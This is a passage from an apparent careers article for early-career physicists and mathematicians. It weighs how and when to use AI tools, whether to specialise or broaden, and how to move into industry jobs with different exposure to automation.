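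Few students need that much, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. But not everyone gets help with the cost. Among the young mathematicians who answered Brandenberger and colleagues' question about paying for AI, only 20% had a subscription from their adviser or research group, and 23% had access through their department or university.

Rules on AI use can vary just as much. The MIT committee recommends that each department choose its rules from a shared set of options, because a student learning the basics needs different rules from a doctoral candidate searching the literature of a familiar subject. If a department has no rules yet, a student should ask their supervisor for written ones.

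### Specialise or broaden?

The American Physical Society's March 2026 session on "future-proofing your science career" offered little practical advice. Chua reports that many early-career physicists came looking for it and got a more philosophical discussion. Two speakers from national laboratories described specialised uses of AI, such as detecting equipment failures. Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed about how far AI would go, but the panel then roughly agreed that people contribute taste, creativity or good questions.

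Taste is worth developing, but it may not protect a career for long. Schwartz and Ginsberg both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within ten years, and a student who starts now will spend about six of those on the doctorate. None of the speakers explained how to acquire taste faster. A student can practise by writing down which of several projects seems most promising, and why, before anyone starts on them, then comparing that judgment with the results a year later.

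*In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, by the science writer Nicole Sharp, argues for deeper expertise. Sharp says that AI-generated text is contaminating the literature, so scientists need better judgement, careful scholarship and clear communication, even though AI companies say their models can replace these skills. Her example is a fake disease that researchers in Gothenburg invented in 2024 to test chatbots. The chatbots repeated it, and so did a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted.

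Sharp advises against copying references from other papers without checking them. In May, the preprint server arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers clearly contain unchecked AI output, such as invented references. A physicist who never uses AI could still copy an invented reference from another paper, and all the co-authors might face the ban. That risk is a good reason to check sources, but it doesn't show that employers will pay more for people who do.

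In APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026), the laser scientist Janelle Shane also favours deep knowledge. She says that expertise in a field will help physicists see past the hype and find the problems that suit AI. Schwartz's own project supports this, because only someone who knew the subject well could have noticed that the formula was wrong.

The argument for learning broad skills is that nobody knows which specialities will survive. Gabi Steinbach, the careers adviser at the University of Maryland, tells students not to ignore current trends but not to "get married to them either" (Chen quotes her in Physics World). Bhattacharya reports that advertisements for faculty jobs in particle physics now focus less on particular experiments and more on general data analysis. In the 2024–25 hiring season, many more of them were for candidates with expertise in AI. These advertisements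 are some of the better evidence on what to learn, though they reflect what departments wanted before AI agents could do so much of the analysis.

A sensible compromise is to know one subject well enough to catch an agent's mistakes, and to spend some time every week outside it. Andrews tells his students, who develop statistical methods, to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research each week from their third year. He expects them to learn this way which problems other researchers have. A theorist could do the same with an experimental group.

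Moreno and colleagues think students will still need to understand and test their code, but won't have to write every line. They add in a footnote that software engineering may become less valuable in industry. Students should therefore learn to program well enough to tell whether code is correct, but shouldn't rely on coding alone to get a job.

### Should students use agents early or late?

Schwartz wants students to start using language models immediately. He recommends buying the $20 subscription and warns against trying a model once, seeing it invent something, and waiting for it to improve. Anthropic, which sells such a subscription, published this advice on its website. Schwartz would probably give the same advice without Anthropic's involvement, since he uses language models for all his own research.

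Andrews, who has no product to sell, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that universities and journals will raise their standards as AI makes research easier, so someone who doesn't keep up could end up worse off than if AI had never existed. He thinks many doctoral students experiment less with these tools than he does, even though he already has tenure. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, told APS News that using a chatbot could cut a coding task from four or five hours to 10 to 15 minutes.

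The opposing argument is that students need the practice. According to 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026), the main product of a student's project is a trained student. Etingof compares using AI for exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. Sarah Demers told Quanta Magazine that it sounds dangerous for junior researchers to use a language model as a "thought partner", because they may not notice when it goes wrong. But if she were a postdoc, she would use one to prepare data and write a first version of the code.

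Some of the young mathematicians have noticed the problem in themselves. One said that asking AI to explain an argument made it harder to work through the next one alone. Another said they got stuck less often but had missed obvious observations, because it was hard to look for a sixth idea after AI had suggested five.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the advice refers to particular tasks. Experiments on learning suggest that people lose practice when AI does the task they are trying to learn, so the cautious advice is probably right for those tasks. A student learning physics can safely let an agent fix the layout of a plot, but shouldn't let it choose an approximation until they have chosen a few themselves.

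Etingof suggests that beginners try a problem themselves, then ask AI for a hint before asking for a solution. If AI produces a proof, they can tell a second model that they are sceptical and ask it to look for mistakes, passing its objections back to the first until the two agree. This agreement is only weak evidence that the proof is correct, because both models can make the same errors. Students still have to check every step, write the proof in their own words and be able to explain it on the spot.

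A physics student could follow the same routine, doing each standard calculation once by hand and then using an agent. This will be slower at first, and students who hand everything to agents may publish more in the meantime. A supervisor can help by agreeing that the first year is for learning, and by saying so in reference letters.

### What young mathematicians want to change

Some of the best suggestions require other people to act. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey asked professors to give doctoral students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and that student remained a mentor throughout the respondent's doctorate.

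The same person suggested that journals require authors to submit a video lecture explaining their paper. This would take an honest author an afternoon and make it harder for people to publish proofs they don't understand, though they could still memorize a script. Another idea was for AI companies to hire people to write up the companies' results properly, which would also create some jobs.

Other respondents wanted every paper to include a standard section on how the authors used AI, and wanted more mathematicians to ask around before starting a problem so that they don't compete by accident. One thought that specialising in teaching might offer better job security. Nobody has tested any of these proposals, and several would mainly benefit the people making them, but most would be easy to try.

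Early-career researchers can also help write the rules for using AI. UC San Diego reports that Karthik Ganapathy, a postdoc there, helped write the Leiden Declaration. On a smaller scale, a research group can agree before starting a project whether members and visitors may put the problem into an AI model. Such an agreement might have prevented the awkward case in which a visiting student used AI to solve a group's problem.

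### When to leave, and for which jobs

Bessis recommends trying the latest tools every year or so to see what they can do, and asking yourself whether the work still matters to you and whether you would do it if you didn't have to earn a living. It is easy to answer these questions vaguely and carry on, so it helps to decide in advance what would make you leave, such as having less than a year of guaranteed funding or finding that an agent can do your next two planned projects without you.

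Leaving academia takes longer than many people expect. Steinbach advises students to start looking for a job two years before they graduate. A postdoc with a two-year contract would have to start on the first day. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that after leaving academic physics, he spent a year trying to get a job in industry. Finance companies wanted people who read books about finance, and data-science companies wanted people who had done data-science projects. A physicist who might leave should therefore do a small project in the new field while still employed in physics.

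Matt Thompson, a physicist at the fusion company Zap Energy, told Chen that job seekers should spend about 20% of their effort on online applications and the other 80% on talking to people. He suggests half-hour calls with people whose jobs look interesting. Carly Saxton of Quantum Computing Inc. says her company is eager to hire former interns. She also warns applicants not to use AI secretly in technical interviews, because companies may reject them for it.

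Thompson and Saxton have useful hiring experience, but their companies benefit when more physicists apply, so Thompson's claim that the value of a physics degree never changes is weak evidence. Steinbach's account of how the data-science boom ended is a better guide, and it shows how quickly a popular alternative can become crowded.

Several of the usual alternatives are also exposed to AI. Many physicists who leave academia go into computing or data science, where agents do many of the same tasks they do in research. The table gives a rough judgement of the main options, based on the tasks involved rather than on employment forecasts.

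| Job | Exposure | Tasks AI can take over | Tasks that are harder to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior programmer | High | Writing, testing and fixing code | Deciding what to build |
| Data science or quantitative finance | High | Standard analysis and modelling | Spotting misleading data, dealing with clients |
| AI research | High, but demand is strong | Running experiments and improving methods | Choosing research directions |
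| Hardware engineering | Lower | Design calculations and control software | Building, aligning and repairing equipment |
| School teaching | Lower | Preparing lessons and marking | Managing and motivating a class |

Quantum computing and fusion companies offer some of the hardware jobs. The French start-up Alice & Bob told Chen that it was hiring 100 people, 25 of them quantum physicists. But jobs at start-ups depend on investors, who can lose interest even if AI can't do the work. A quantum physicist who only runs simulations is more exposed to AI than one who can repair the refrigerator that cools the chip.

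A forecast alone is a poor reason to leave a field. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better at reading scans. Bessis points out that ten years later the United States is short of radiologists. A student who gave up radiology in 2016 would have missed out on a well-paid job. One wrong forecast doesn't mean physics is safe, though, and AI is far more capable now than in 2016.
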